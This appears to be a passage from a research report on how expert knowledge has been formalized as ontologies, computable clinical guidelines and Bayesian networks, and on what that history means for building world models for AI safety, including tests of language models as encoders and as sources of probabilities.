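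Curators of the Gene Ontology read more carefully, but the task is still hard. In a 2005 study by Evelyn Camon and colleagues, curators who read the same papers chose exactly the same term about 39 per cent of the time. Most of their other choices were broader or narrower versions of each other's terms, which matters less. In 2007, Craig Jones and colleagues estimated that 28 to 30 per cent of the curated annotations in one database were wrong, and 49 per cent of those that curators had inferred from similar genes. They made both estimates indirectly, by adding known errors to the data and measuring the effect.

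The definitions can also be wrong. In 2011 Rector and two colleagues found that SNOMED CT's hierarchy placed some disorders of the foot among disorders of the pelvis. No physician believes this, but it followed from separate statements about anatomy that each looked reasonable. A reader checking those statements one at a time would probably have missed the error.

Genetics can tolerate error rates like these, but a safety proof, which a single false premise can undo, cannot.

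### The Semantic Web

In 2001 Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, proposed with two colleagues that websites should publish data in a form programs could reason about. They imagined a program that would arrange a mother's physiotherapy by comparing clinics' appointments with her insurer's rules and her children's schedules. Standards bodies soon produced the necessary languages. But in 2006 Berners-Lee, Nigel Shadbolt and Wendy Hall admitted that the idea remained "largely unrealized".

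One explanation is that agreement takes too much effort. The clinics and insurers in the example would all have to define "treatment" compatibly. For *Ontology Engineering with Large Language Models*, García-Fernández, Verhoosel and colleagues interviewed 11 practitioners, most of them ontology engineers, who named long discussions with stakeholders as a main difficulty. But building an ontology is slow even without a committee. In an example from the same paper, an experienced engineer took about 40 hours to extend an existing greenhouse ontology with concepts for robots and the obstacles they meet. Berners-Lee and his colleagues responded to concerns about the effort by arguing that a larger community can spread it over more users. This does lower the average effort per user, but the average doesn't show who has to do the work.

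The mismatch between who did the work and who benefited explains more. A clinic had to mark up its own timetable, but the benefit went to patients and to companies that wrote scheduling programs, few of which existed yet. The later success of schema.org supports this explanation. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched it in 2011 as a simple vocabulary for describing things such as recipes, events and products, and websites that used it could get more prominent search results. Four years later, about 31 per cent of pages in a sample of 10 billion used it, according to an article by Ramanathan Guha, who had earlier helped to lead Cyc, and two colleagues. Schema.org also supports very little reasoning and accepts untidy data, so its success could be due to its simplicity as well as to the search reward, and the two effects are hard to separate.

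The third explanation is drift, meaning that the domain changes and the ontology goes out of date. Drift explains well why abandoned ontologies become useless, and the Gene Ontology and SNOMED CT both need permanent staff to stay current. It explains low uptake less well, since most websites never published such data.

### Disagreement and translation

García-Fernández and colleagues say the discussions were long because domain knowledge is hard to translate into standard elements, especially when the experts lack technical training. Their interviewees were mostly engineers, who see the experts struggle with the formal language and may be less aware of how much the experts disagree with one another.

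The two problems call for different remedies. The eye study is mostly about translation. A physician who gives the same phrase two different codes has not changed his mind about the eye, so the inconsistency must come from the vocabulary or the software, and better search tools or clearer definitions could reduce it. The chitin mistake was also a problem of expression, because the biologists agreed on the facts once they saw it.

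Other disputes would remain in any language. Some physicians consider a patient dead once the brain has permanently stopped working, while others disagree if the heart is still beating. Both definitions are easy to write formally. Translating them perfectly would only make the conflict more obvious, and someone with authority would still have to choose between them. The geologists who accepted so little of each other's knowledge bases may have had both problems, and the study could not separate them.

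A model can sometimes keep two conflicting views, as Cyc's contexts do and as the British research agency ARIA plans for its modelling language. Suppose one engineer believes that the water tank's valve shuts at once and another believes that it takes two minutes. A controller that stops filling above 85 litres is safe on either view, so they can use it without settling the question, although the tank will hold less water than the first engineer thinks it could. This works because both engineers describe the same valve and differ only over how long it takes to shut. If they disagreed about what counts as an overflow, a proof for one definition might not apply to the other.

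## Why have clinical guidelines been hard to formalize?

In a clinical guideline, a committee of specialists recommends how to diagnose or treat a condition, usually after reviewing the research. Developers can start turning it into software without interviewing an expert, because the committee has already put its recommendations into words. *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines* gives this as one reason computerized guidelines are attractive. If tacit knowledge fully explained the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, guidelines should have been easy to formalize.

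Clinical guidelines have been hard to formalize because committees write them for physicians, who use their training and common sense to fill in whatever the text leaves open. Since about 1990, researchers have been building computer-interpretable guidelines, which software can apply to a patient's record. The work is still slow because the person encoding a guideline has to fill these gaps in advance, often without knowing what the committee would have wanted.

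### One sentence, 32 programs

Suppose a guideline on heart failure includes the sentence "consider a beta-blocker if symptoms persist". Beta-blockers are drugs that slow the heart. The sentence and the two encodings below are invented, but anyone encoding the sentence would have to make every choice in the table.

| Question | First encoder | Second encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Which symptoms count? | any breathlessness | breathlessness that limits ordinary activity |
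| When do they "persist"? | reported at two visits at least four weeks apart | still present eight weeks after the first drug |
| Who is an exception? | patients with asthma | patients with asthma or a very slow heartbeat |
| What if the record doesn't mention asthma? | assume there is none | ask the physician |
| What does "consider" mean? | show a reminder | add the drug to a list of options |

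For example, a patient might have started her first heart drug six weeks ago and reported breathlessness on the stairs at two visits five weeks apart, with no mention of asthma in her record. The first program would show its reminder today. The second would do nothing for another two weeks and then, if she was still breathless, display a question about asthma. Neither encoder has misread the sentence. Even if each of the five questions had only two reasonable answers, they would allow 2⁵ = 32 different programs, and most of the questions have more than two.

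The encoder has to decide case by case how the program should handle missing data. Many logic languages treat any fact that is not in the record as false, which logicians call the closed-world assumption. Under this assumption, a program treats a patient whose asthma entry is blank as not having asthma, and may recommend a drug that can tighten an asthmatic's airways. It also recommends nothing when the entry for symptoms is blank, even though the patient may need treatment.

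"Consider" is hard to formalize for a different reason. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for England and Wales, uses "offer" for its strong recommendations and "consider" where the benefit is less certain. A physician can follow a "consider" recommendation by thinking about the drug and deciding against it. The record will then show no prescription, so software that checks whether physicians followed the guideline can't distinguish this physician from one who never thought about the drug.

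Real guidelines have the same gaps. One American guideline on opioids stated that long-acting drugs work for "continuous, chronic pain", but did not specify which drugs were long-acting or which pain was continuous. *Designing an automated clinical decision support system to match clinical practice guidelines* describes how the encoder had to take such questions to the specialists who ran a pain clinic. The team also wrote out every rule in very precise English. So the project still needed to elicit knowledge from the specialists, although it did so to fill gaps in a published text.

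### Arden Syntax and the curly braces

In 1989, researchers met at Columbia University's Arden Homestead conference centre to find a way for hospitals to share medical rules. Several hospitals had useful programs, but each wrote its logic differently. *The arden syntax for medical logic modules* (Pryor and Hripcsak, 1993) reports that moving a rule to another hospital took almost as much effort as creating it. The group designed a language, Arden Syntax, only for rules that were useful on their own.

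Pryor and Hripcsak give a sample rule for an antibiotic combination that can reduce a patient's neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. The rule runs whenever the laboratory stores a new neutrophil count. It displays a warning if the patient is taking the combination, the latest count is below 1,000 and the count is falling. Another hospital could copy this logic unchanged.

But the program also has to find the absolute neutrophil count (ANC). In the sample, it reads the last two results of the past week from `{query for ANC}`. Arden Syntax doesn't define what goes between the curly braces, because each hospital has its own database and its own names for tests. When Pryor and Hripcsak reviewed existing hospital systems, they found so much variety that they did not attempt a common way of asking for data. Each hospital that borrows a rule must rewrite the part in braces by hand, which became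 known as the curly braces problem.

The rewriting involves medical judgement as well as database work. Pryor and Hripcsak give the example of digoxin, a heart drug that can disturb the heartbeat if the patient's potassium is low. A physician looking for the potassium level will skip a sample in which the blood cells have burst, since burst cells release potassium, and will ignore a result from four years ago. If the record gives 56.6 millimoles per litre, the physician will suspect a laboratory error. A program includes these checks only if someone has written them in. Two hospitals using identical logic can therefore get different warnings if one retrieves its data more carefully.

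The designers were open about this. They left a space in each module for the name of a local specialist, and the borrowing hospital had to fill it in and accept responsibility. Seventeen institutions were adopting the language in 1993, but *Executing medical logic modules expressed in ArdenML using Drools* (2012) reported that it was still not widely used after nearly two decades. Suggested reasons included the difficulty of mapping local data, the complicated syntax, the lack of a generally available compiler and the scarcity of decision support in hospitals generally.

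### Languages for a course of treatment

An Arden module handles one warning or suggestion, but a guideline often describes weeks of care, with tests, choices and changes of treatment. In the 1990s, several groups designed languages, including GLIF (the Guideline Interchange Format), PROforma and Asbru, that represent a guideline as a network of tasks.

| Language | What the encoder can express | How it could handle the beta-blocker sentence |
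|---|---|---|
| GLIF | a flowchart of decisions, actions and patient states, with smaller flowcharts inside it | a decision box after the first drug, with a branch for patients who still have symptoms |
| PROforma | plans, actions, requests for information, and decisions with arguments for and against each option | symptoms argue for the drug, asthma argues against it, and the physician sees both |
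| Asbru | plans with goals, detailed timing, and conditions for starting, stopping or completing them | a plan that starts when symptoms have lasted long enough and stops if the heart becomes too slow |

PROforma suits the word "consider" in a guideline well, because it can present reasons without issuing an order. Asbru can record the goal of a treatment. *Design of a bi-directional methodology for automated assessment of compliance* gives the example of a plan to administer a beta-blocker twice a day to bring diastolic blood pressure below 85. A program that has access to this goal could detect that a physician had reached it with another drug.

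A more expressive language doesn't supply the missing values, though. In Asbru, an encoder can specify something's earliest and latest start and finish times, and its shortest and longest duration. The encoder can also leave any of these blank, and often has to in order to translate "persist" faithfully.

In *Comparing computer-interpretable guideline models* (2003), Peleg, Tu and colleagues compared six languages, including these three. Each language's creators encoded parts of the same two guidelines, one on chronic cough and one on high blood pressure. The languages were similar in how they organised plans and described medical concepts and patient data, but differed more in how they modelled decisions and represented goals. Because each group used its own language, the study shows what experts could do with the languages, but not how well an ordinary hospital team could have used them.

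A decade later, Peleg's review *Computer-interpretable clinical guidelines* (2013) sorted the research into eight themes, of which modelling languages were only one. Others included connecting guidelines to medical records, checking them, handling exceptions and keeping them up to date. No format has become standard since. *Data-Driven Guideline Adherence in Data Representation and Compliance Measurement*, a 2026 review of 24 studies, found that the most common format was a notation for drawing business processes, used in six of them.

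### What encoders add to the text

In *Computerizing guidelines to improve care and patient outcomes*, Tierney and colleagues (1995) tried to put a US government heart failure guideline into a network of physicians' workstations. The guideline already had a flowchart, but it often lacked the definitions a program would need to follow it, such as how severe a symptom had to be or what counted as an adverse event. It also made no allowance for patients who had other diseases or took other drugs, and gave no timing for most treatments and follow-up visits. Tierney and colleagues thought the guideline gave physicians good general guidance, but would need extensive translation into local terms before anyone could use it to assess the quality of care.

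Getting a guideline to run on a computer did not necessarily change how physicians treated patients. *Effects of computerized guidelines for managing heart disease in primary care* (Tierney, Overhage and Murray, 2003) reports a randomized trial of computer-generated suggestions with 706 outpatients. Physicians who were shown the suggestions followed 23 per cent of them, while the control patients' physicians, who did not see the suggestions, took 22 per cent of the suggested actions anyway.

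People who encode guidelines also fill the gaps differently. In 1998 Vimla Patel and colleagues studied how physicians and computer scientists at three sites translated the same guideline on a brain disorder into GLIF. The physicians added information and structure that were not in the text, drawing on their understanding of the disease. The computer scientists kept closer to the wording and mostly added only what GLIF required. When the two groups worked together, their versions were more consistent and combined both kinds of knowledge.

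So readers still needed tacit knowledge to interpret the written guidelines. Having physicians do the encoding would not necessarily solve this, because their additions might reflect what the committee had meant or only what they themselves believed, and the finished program would look the same either way. The evidence on encoders is also thin. In a follow-up study, *Analysis of the process of encoding guidelines*, Patel, Branch and colleagues filmed only two specialists in medical computing as they encoded two guidelines.

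### Protocure: proving things about a guideline

The European project Protocure went further and tried to prove mathematically that guidelines had the properties their authors wanted. *Improving medical protocols by formal methods* (ten Teije, Marcos and colleagues, 2006) describes the project's work on two published documents, one by the American Academy of Pediatrics on jaundice in healthy newborns and one on type 2 diabetes that Dutch general practitioners used daily. The researchers modelled both in Asbru, then translated the models into the language of KIV, a program that helps people construct and check proofs.

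They found these problems in the documents while writing the Asbru versions, before they had tried to prove anything:

| Guideline | Ambiguous | Incomplete | Inconsistent | Redundant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaundice | 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 17 |
| Diabetes | 4 | 38 | 0 | 2 | 44 |

Of the 61 problems, 48 were cases of missing information. For instance, physicians were supposed to look for a "rapid" rise in bilirubin, the substance that turns the skin yellow, but the jaundice guideline gave no rate. One inconsistency concerned babies who become jaundiced within 24 hours of birth. The guideline was for healthy newborns, and its definition of healthy excluded these babies, but it also recommended a blood test for them.

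Three medical experts reviewed a selection of the results. They did not think most of the jaundice problems were clinically serious, though one of them, who also helped develop guidelines, thought some showed a lack of care. They considered about half of the diabetes problems very serious, and one extremely serious. This was a small panel, and the counts depend on what the researchers regarded as a problem. Yet both documents had already been peer reviewed, and translating them still exposed many problems.

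Deciding what the guideline's sentences meant was the hard and useful part. Translating the Asbru version into KIV took much less effort and could have been up to 80 per cent automatic, but the researchers could not strictly claim that this step improved the original text.

One of the proofs showed that, during intensive light therapy, a baby's bilirubin level falls by at least one milligram per decilitre within four to six hours. KIV found the proof automatically, in more than a thousand steps. But the result was easy, as ten Teije and colleagues acknowledge, because the plan requires physicians to stop the therapy if the level isn't falling. The proof therefore shows that the plan doesn't continue a failing treatment, but it can't show that light therapy works, because that depends on how babies respond to it.

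Another proof failed when the researchers checked the guideline against a separate committee's recommendation that physicians take no more than one bilirubin test after light therapy ends. If a baby has the therapy once and then stays under observation for more than 24 hours, the guideline can lead to two tests. The researchers could complete the proof only by assuming that bilirubin is normal when therapy stops and stays normal afterwards, and that observation lasts less than a day. The experts agreed that these assumptions hold for most newborns.

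Two of these assumptions describe what happens in a baby's body, so they amount to a small world model. When a proof failed, the researchers worked out which assumption would repair it and asked the experts about that assumption, rather than asking physicians to describe all the effects of light therapy in advance. This is a much narrower question, similar to how TEIRESIAS prompted physicians for a missing rule about a particular patient. However, the guarantee covers only babies for whom the assumptions hold.

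The exercise took more than a person-year for two guidelines, though it was the first of its kind, and it needed a medical expert, a knowledge engineer and a specialist in formal proof. Keeping the results current would have taken further work. Balser, Coltell and colleagues note in *Protocure* that committees revise most guidelines every three to five years and that each revision makes the old proofs obsolete. They planned techniques for identifying which proofs a change had affected, so that they could redo only those.

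### Why the text has gaps

Some of the missing information is familiar to any physician, so the committee had no reason to include it. It is tacit in Collins's sense of being left unsaid, and an encoder can recover it by asking. Other gaps are mistakes, such as the contradictory advice about babies with early jaundice.

But a committee may also write "rapid" because no study supports an exact number, because its members disagree, or because it wants physicians to use their judgement. Ten Teije and colleagues accept that some vagueness is deliberate and leaves room for local practice, though they think guidelines should say so openly. In these cases the committee has no exact number to give an interviewer. An encoder who chooses 0.2 milligrams per decilitre an hour has made a new medical recommendation that no committee has reviewed.

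Protocure did not sort its 48 omissions by cause, so we can't tell which cause is most common. One physician could fill the gaps that every physician fills in the same way, but someone with authority has to decide the ones the committee left open on purpose, as in the dispute over when a patient has died.

### Shared data standards

Hospitals now have a partial solution to the curly braces problem. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is a widely adopted standard for exchanging health records, with common definitions for items such as patients, conditions and observations. Clinical Quality Language (CQL) lets people write medical logic that refers to those items. A CQL rule can check whether a patient has a diagnosis of diabetes and a prescription for insulin, using codes from a shared vocabulary such as SNOMED CT. A hospital still has to map its own records to FHIR, but it can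 do much of that work once instead of rewriting a query for every rule it borrows.

The mapping remains difficult. *Implementing Taiwan National Health Insurance Quality Indicators as Clinical Quality Language*, published in October 2026, notes that rules still need adapting to local records and working practices, that translating them from prose can change their meaning, and that there is little evidence of validated use in production. *LLM-in-the-Loop execution of clinical quality language* points out that CQL works only on structured data. A laboratory result is easy to find in that form, but a physician may have recorded "still breathless" only in a typed note.

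The World Health Organization introduced its SMART Guidelines in 2021 to close the gaps in the text earlier. It publishes the ordinary guideline, then a more detailed version used to plan software, which lists the data a clinic must collect and sets out decisions in tables. Clinicians can read this version and countries can adapt it before anyone writes code. The later stages are machine-readable and executable. *Development of computable guidelines*, by Chehab, Lathrop and colleagues, includes a checklist that similarly advises guideline writers to work with software specialists from the beginning. Both approaches leave more decisions to people with the authority to make them, but they also give the committee more work.

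### Language models as encoders

Language models can now do much of the translation from guideline text to formal rules. The most detailed recent test is *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues, 2026). It used Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken, to translate the diagnosis and staging advice in NICE's guidelines on pancreatic and lung cancer. The model listed the relevant medical terms, defined the relations between them, and then wrote rules in a logic language. It produced 40 rules for pancreatic cancer and 56 for lung cancer, all in valid syntax.

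Three clinicians compared the rules with the original text, using a version in restricted English to help them. They judged most of the translations correct, but the average for lung cancer was only about 55 per cent. Lung cancer was the harder test because all six worked examples in the instructions came from the pancreatic guideline. When the model wrote the rules in a single step, with the same examples, it did about as well on lung cancer, at 58 per cent.

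The model rarely invented content. More often, it left something out, such as the word "urgent" or the disease for which a patient needed surveillance. It also lost the order of events in a recommendation to scan the pancreas before draining the bile duct. Some statements did not become rules at all, including one that every regional cancer organisation should have rapid access to a type of scan. Gupta and colleagues argue that a partly wrong rule is easier to correct than a missing one. That is true for a reviewer who has the guideline open, but a rule missing the word "urgent" still runs and looks sensible to anyone who sees only the program.

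A translation can be accurate and still leave open the questions that made the beta-blocker sentence difficult. For example, one recommendation is to consider an urgent scan for people aged 60 and over who have lost weight and have at least one of seven other symptoms. The model encoded the age and the list correctly, but it didn't specify how much weight loss counts or over what period, and it kept "consider" as a label. This was faithful to the text, which was what the reviewers were assessing.

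Gupta and colleagues then tried the pancreatic rules on 20 short patient descriptions written by oncologists. Their reference answers, which clinicians had validated, contained 77 recommendations. The program made 59 of these, missed 18, and added seven that were wrong. It produced exactly the right set for only six patients. Seven of the 18 misses involved the same recommendation, so one recurring fault can account for much of the error. The 20 descriptions tested only about two-thirds of the rules.

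Most of these errors came from the facts about the patients, not the rules. A language model had to translate each description into terms the rules could use, and it sometimes omitted or added facts. This is close to the old curly braces problem, since the logic was sound but the program didn't get the right data. Gupta and colleagues also warn that their logic language treats missing facts as false, so incomplete hospital records could trigger the wrong rules.

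They did not measure how much time the method saved clinicians, and they call for a comparison with manual encoding. The model clearly wrote the rules faster than a person could have, but three clinicians still had to check each one, and someone would have to fix the wrong ones.

Other systems avoid the hardest sentences or leave the interpretation until later. *MedGuideX* (2026) uses a language model to extract recommendations and turn them into decision trees, which then become short programs. It discards any recommendation that doesn't have the form of a condition followed by an action. That makes sense for training language models in clinical reasoning, which is its purpose, but a hospital can't discard part of a guideline because it is hard to encode. The final check compares each program with its decision tree, so it would not catch a mistake in the tree itself.

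*CPGPrompt* (2026) also turns guidelines into decision trees, but has a language model apply them to the patient. The model can then judge whether symptoms have "persisted" in a particular case, as a physician would, so nobody needs to choose a number of weeks in advance. But then there is no fixed definition to inspect or use in a proof, and the model may interpret the word differently for the next patient. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) compares this approach with fixed rules on the same inputs, to work out which parts of the job each should do.

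Gupta and colleagues suggest that NICE could also use automatic translation while it is still writing a guideline. If a model omits a recommendation or translates it badly, the original wording may be vague, and the committee could decide what it meant by a word like "rapid" before publishing the guideline.

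## Can experts supply the structure and numbers of a probabilistic model?

Fixed rules need an exact threshold even for a word like "rapid". In a probabilistic model, an expert can instead say how likely an outcome is. Some AI safety proposals require world models of this kind, with causes, effects and probabilities. The closest precedent is the Bayesian network, which engineers have built with experts since the 1980s.

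The structure of a Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with no loops. Each variable has a table of numbers that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Suppose the water tank can overflow because its valve sticks or rain leaks through the roof, so arrows run from both to "overflow". If the roof leaks with probability 0.1, the valve sticks with probability 0.02, and the tank overflows with probability 0.9 when both happen, the chance of all three is 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.0018.

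This multiplication is valid only if the roof and the valve are independent, which is what the missing arrow between them means. If a leaking roof also rusts the valve, the structure is wrong, and better numbers in the existing tables will not fix it.

### Eleven numbers instead of 1,024

A probabilistic model of an effect with ten yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of causes. A physician would have to judge, for instance, how likely a symptom is in a patient with the first, fourth and ninth diseases but none of the others, and few physicians will have met such a patient.

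The usual shortcut, the noisy-OR, assumes that each cause present has its own separate chance of producing the effect. The effect is absent only if every one of them fails to produce it. A "leak" term, *p*₀, covers causes that are missing from the model. The formula is:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀) × (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × …

The product includes the leak and only those causes that are present. Ten causes therefore need eleven numbers.

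*Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (Heckerman, 1991) gives the example of peritonitis, an inflammation of the lining of the abdomen. Appendicitis can cause it when irritating substances leak from the appendix, and a ruptured ectopic pregnancy can cause it by bleeding into the abdomen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that appendicitis has a 0.3 chance of causing peritonitis, the ruptured pregnancy has a 0.6 chance, and all other causes together have a 0.01 chance. If the causes act independently, a patient with both conditions has peritonitis with probability 1 − 0.99 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 0.72, so the expert doesn't have to estimate the probability for that combination.

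The shortcut works here because the two conditions act by separate routes. It fails if one cause blocks another, or if causes do harm only together. Suppose a basement has a main pump and a backup. The floor stays dry if either pump fails alone, so an expert would correctly give each failure a zero chance of causing a flood. The noisy-OR would give almost no chance of a flood when both fail, although a flood is nearly certain. Hospitals and power grids rely heavily on backups, so someone has to find these combinations before asking an expert for the eleven numbers.

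### Pathfinder

Researchers considered using probability in medical programs in the early 1970s but mostly abandoned it. Shortliffe, who had built MYCIN, recalls in his foreword to Heckerman's book that probability seemed to need false assumptions of independence, too many numbers, and too much computing. MYCIN's certainty factors were one of the substitutes.

Pathfinder brought probability back to expert systems. It helped pathologists identify lymph node diseases from what they saw under a microscope, and its knowledge came from one specialist, Bharat Nathwani. Early versions assumed that, once the disease was known, no finding made any other more or less likely. Heckerman knew this was inaccurate, but he recalls in *Heckerthoughts* (2023) that the first version worked well enough for the builders to start a company.

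When he and Nathwani tried to draw the real dependencies among more than 100 findings, they failed. They succeeded once Nathwani could consider two similar diseases at a time, identify the findings that distinguished them, and draw the connections among those findings. Software then merged the small diagrams into a large one. The whole process took about 35 hours, plus 8 hours to list the diseases and findings. The mathematical guarantee behind the merging did not cover probabilities of zero, so Nathwani also spent more than 8 hours checking the merged diagram, a task he called "quite painful".

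The finished network needed 74,854 probabilities. Nathwani grouped diseases for which a finding was equally likely, so he supplied only 13,736 of the probabilities and the software derived the rest. The presence of dead cells, for example, depends on how aggressive a disease is, so one set of numbers applied to every disease of the same aggressiveness. The whole job took 39 hours, or about ten seconds per number he supplied.

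Other experts might be much slower, since Nathwani had been trained in estimating probabilities and, according to *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder*, was quite comfortable with them. Even so, he could rarely reproduce one of his own estimates to more than one significant figure.

Heckerman compared the new network with the previous version on 53 cases that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani. A less specialised pathologist entered the findings, and Nathwani gave his own probabilities for the diseases from the same findings. The new network led to the same diagnosis as Nathwani's probabilities in 50 cases, and the old version in 47. In the 12 cases where Nathwani rated the new network much higher, the most common reason was that its structure had let Heckerman ask him easier questions, which produced better probabilities.

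Nathwani supplied both the model and the standard for judging it, so the test shows that Pathfinder reproduced his judgement. Heckerman had good reason not to use the patients' true diseases as the standard. In a separate study, a non-specialist's mistakes in recognising findings under the microscope were large enough to hide any difference between the more careful version of the model and the other one.

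### The oesophageal cancer network

In a Dutch project, the numbers were much harder to get than the structure. Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues (2002), in *Probabilities for a probabilistic network*, describe a network they built with two cancer specialists to help choose treatments for oesophageal cancer. They drew the network's arrows by asking the specialists what could cause an effect and what signs a cause could have, and found this relatively straightforward.

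They then looked for probabilities in the medical literature and found almost none they could use. Papers often gave the reverse of the probability the network needed, such as the share of patients who smoked instead of the chance that a smoker would develop the disease. The hospital had too few patient records to estimate the numbers directly.

So the team had to ask the specialists for the probabilities, and spent over a year trying standard methods without success. The specialists disliked marking probabilities on a bare line. They could not imagine a hundred patients with the same rare combination of features, and they took far too long to choose between hypothetical gambles.

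In the method that finally worked, each question described a patient in ordinary words and appeared beside a vertical scale marked with both numbers and phrases such as "probable" and "fifty-fifty". The specialists now gave 150 to 175 probabilities an hour. This rate makes the method look slightly better than it was, since 412 of the 900 numbers were 0 or 1, including 144 that followed from the definition of the cancer's stage.

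The specialists also began to volunteer comparisons, such as that patients with one shape of tumour were "10% worse off" than patients with another. The team took this to mean that a tenth of the patients at each depth of invasion would move to the next deepest. If the four depths had probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent for the shape with the better outlook, they would have 36, 31, 21 and 12 per cent for the other. The team calculated 241 of the 900 numbers this way.

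Van der Gaag and colleagues could check 368 of the numbers against old patient records. For 68 per cent of these numbers, the specialists' figure fell within the range that the records supported. But the ranges averaged 25 percentage points wide, so this was an easy test to pass.

At first, the network's prediction matched the recorded stage of the cancer for only 80 of 156 patients, or 51 per cent. The team then corrected errors in the records, added three missing variables for diagnostic tests, and entered some facts it had left out. Accuracy rose to 85 per cent on the same patients. The paper describes no general revision of the probabilities between the two evaluations, so most of the improvement seems to have come from better data and structure. Testing the network on new patients would have given a fairer estimate of its final accuracy.

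### Which was harder, the structure or the numbers?

| | Pathfinder | Oesophageal network |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 63 diseases, 108 findings | 39 variables |
| Probabilities needed | 74,854 | 900 |
| Given directly by experts | 13,736 | 659 |
| Work on structure | 43 hours, plus checking | 11 interviews of 2–4 hours |
| Work on numbers | 39 hours | over a year of failed attempts, then 150–175 an hour |
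| Result | same diagnosis as the expert in 50 of 53 cases | recorded stage in 51% of patients, then 85% after changes |

The Dutch team called the numbers the hardest and most time-consuming part. However, an earlier paper from the project, *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (1999), suggests that the structure took longer. Drawing the full diagram, with over 70 variables, took about two years of two-hour interviews held every two or three weeks. Once the new method was ready, the numbers for the 40-variable part took two months. The two papers may count different interviews, but the structure took a good deal of work in both projects.

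Difficulty with numbers also seems easier to notice and fix than a missing variable. An expert who can't give a probability will say so, and the engineer can try another kind of question. Druzdzel and van der Gaag, in *Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks* (1995), proposed accepting whatever an expert was willing to say, such as that one event is more likely than another, and working out which sets of probabilities were consistent with it. Experts don't report missing variables this way. The Dutch team discovered it had left out three tests only after the network gave the wrong stage for many patients.

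### Scoring the experts

Both networks depended on one or two specialists, whose errors could all have been in the same direction. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed the "classical model" in the 1980s to combine several experts' judgments, weighting each expert by how well they judge uncertainty.

The experts first answer seed questions, which are questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. In a study of food poisoning, for example, experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw minced beef had tested positive for salmonella, and the answer was 200. For each question, the experts give a middle estimate and a range they think has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value.

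The method then scores each expert on statistical accuracy and informativeness. Statistical accuracy measures whether the truth falls inside and outside the expert's ranges as often as it should. Over 20 questions, about two true answers should fall outside a 90 per cent range. If ten do, five on each side, and the other ten divide evenly around the middle estimates, the accuracy score is about 0.0001, which is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do so badly by chance. Informativeness is higher for narrower ranges, and is included because anyone can be accurate by giving enormous ones. The product of the two scores determines how much weight the expert's answers to the real questions receive.

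Most experts do badly on accuracy. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, reviewed 49 studies with 530 experts. About three-quarters of the experts scored below 0.05, low enough for a conventional statistical test to reject their probabilities. Overconfidence (giving ranges that are too narrow) is a common cause, but an expert whose estimates are always too high would also fail.

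The differences between experts were also too large to be due to luck. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If the experts had been equally good, the real panel's average accuracy should have beaten 95 per cent of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20.

It is harder to tell whether weighting helps on new questions, because researchers seldom learn the true answers to the questions a study is meant to answer. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies when the same seed questions were used to set the weights and to test them. Cooke and colleagues later set the weights with about 80 per cent of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, and performance weights still beat equal weights in 42 of 49 studies.

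*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that early studies judged the method by the same product of scores that it uses to set the weights. This objection also applies to the 42 wins. Cooke and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the middle estimates, which the weights do not directly reward. Averaging the experts' middle estimates typically gave errors 1.65 times as large as performance weighting did, and 1.46 times as large as combining the experts' whole distributions with equal weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for ranges and combining them properly. Scoring the experts reduced the typical error by only about another 12 per cent.

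The weights can also be unstable. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), Bolger and Rowe argued that ten seed questions are too few to tell whether an expert is well calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues found that seven of the experts could receive either all the weight or none, depending on which 13 of the questions were used.

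A common version of the method gives no weight to experts who score below a cut-off, which is chosen to give the best result on the seed questions. In simulations with eight experts and 20 seed questions, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) found that this version put nearly all the weight on one or two experts and gained little or nothing on new questions. Weights without the optimised cut-off clearly beat equal weights. The evidence supports measuring experts' calibration, but not relying on whoever happens to score best on a short test.

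### Probabilities from language models

A language model can fill in thousands of table entries without fatigue. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Nafar, Venable and colleagues, 2025) used language models to estimate the probabilities in 80 published networks, on subjects from health care to finance. The estimates were better than random numbers, equal probabilities, or figures calculated from the model's next-word probabilities.

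These standards are easy to beat, and the models may have seen some of the published networks in training. The experiment also tested only the numbers in existing networks, so it can't show whether a model would notice a missing variable or arrow. Nafar and colleagues suggest combining a model's probabilities with real data, which seems sensible because the data can correct a poor starting estimate wherever there are enough cases.

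Cooke's method can also score language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) used seed questions to weight several models by subject. This gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though not the best result on every measure. It was most useful when some of the models were unreliable. Seed questions are easy to find for subjects with established answers but much harder for events that have not happened yet.

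### Models of AI misuse

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has used both human experts and language models to estimate how much AI helps cybercriminals. A pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), considered a single probability in one attack scenario. It was 25 per cent without AI, and experts thought the language models of the time raised it to 30–35 per cent, though they disagreed widely.

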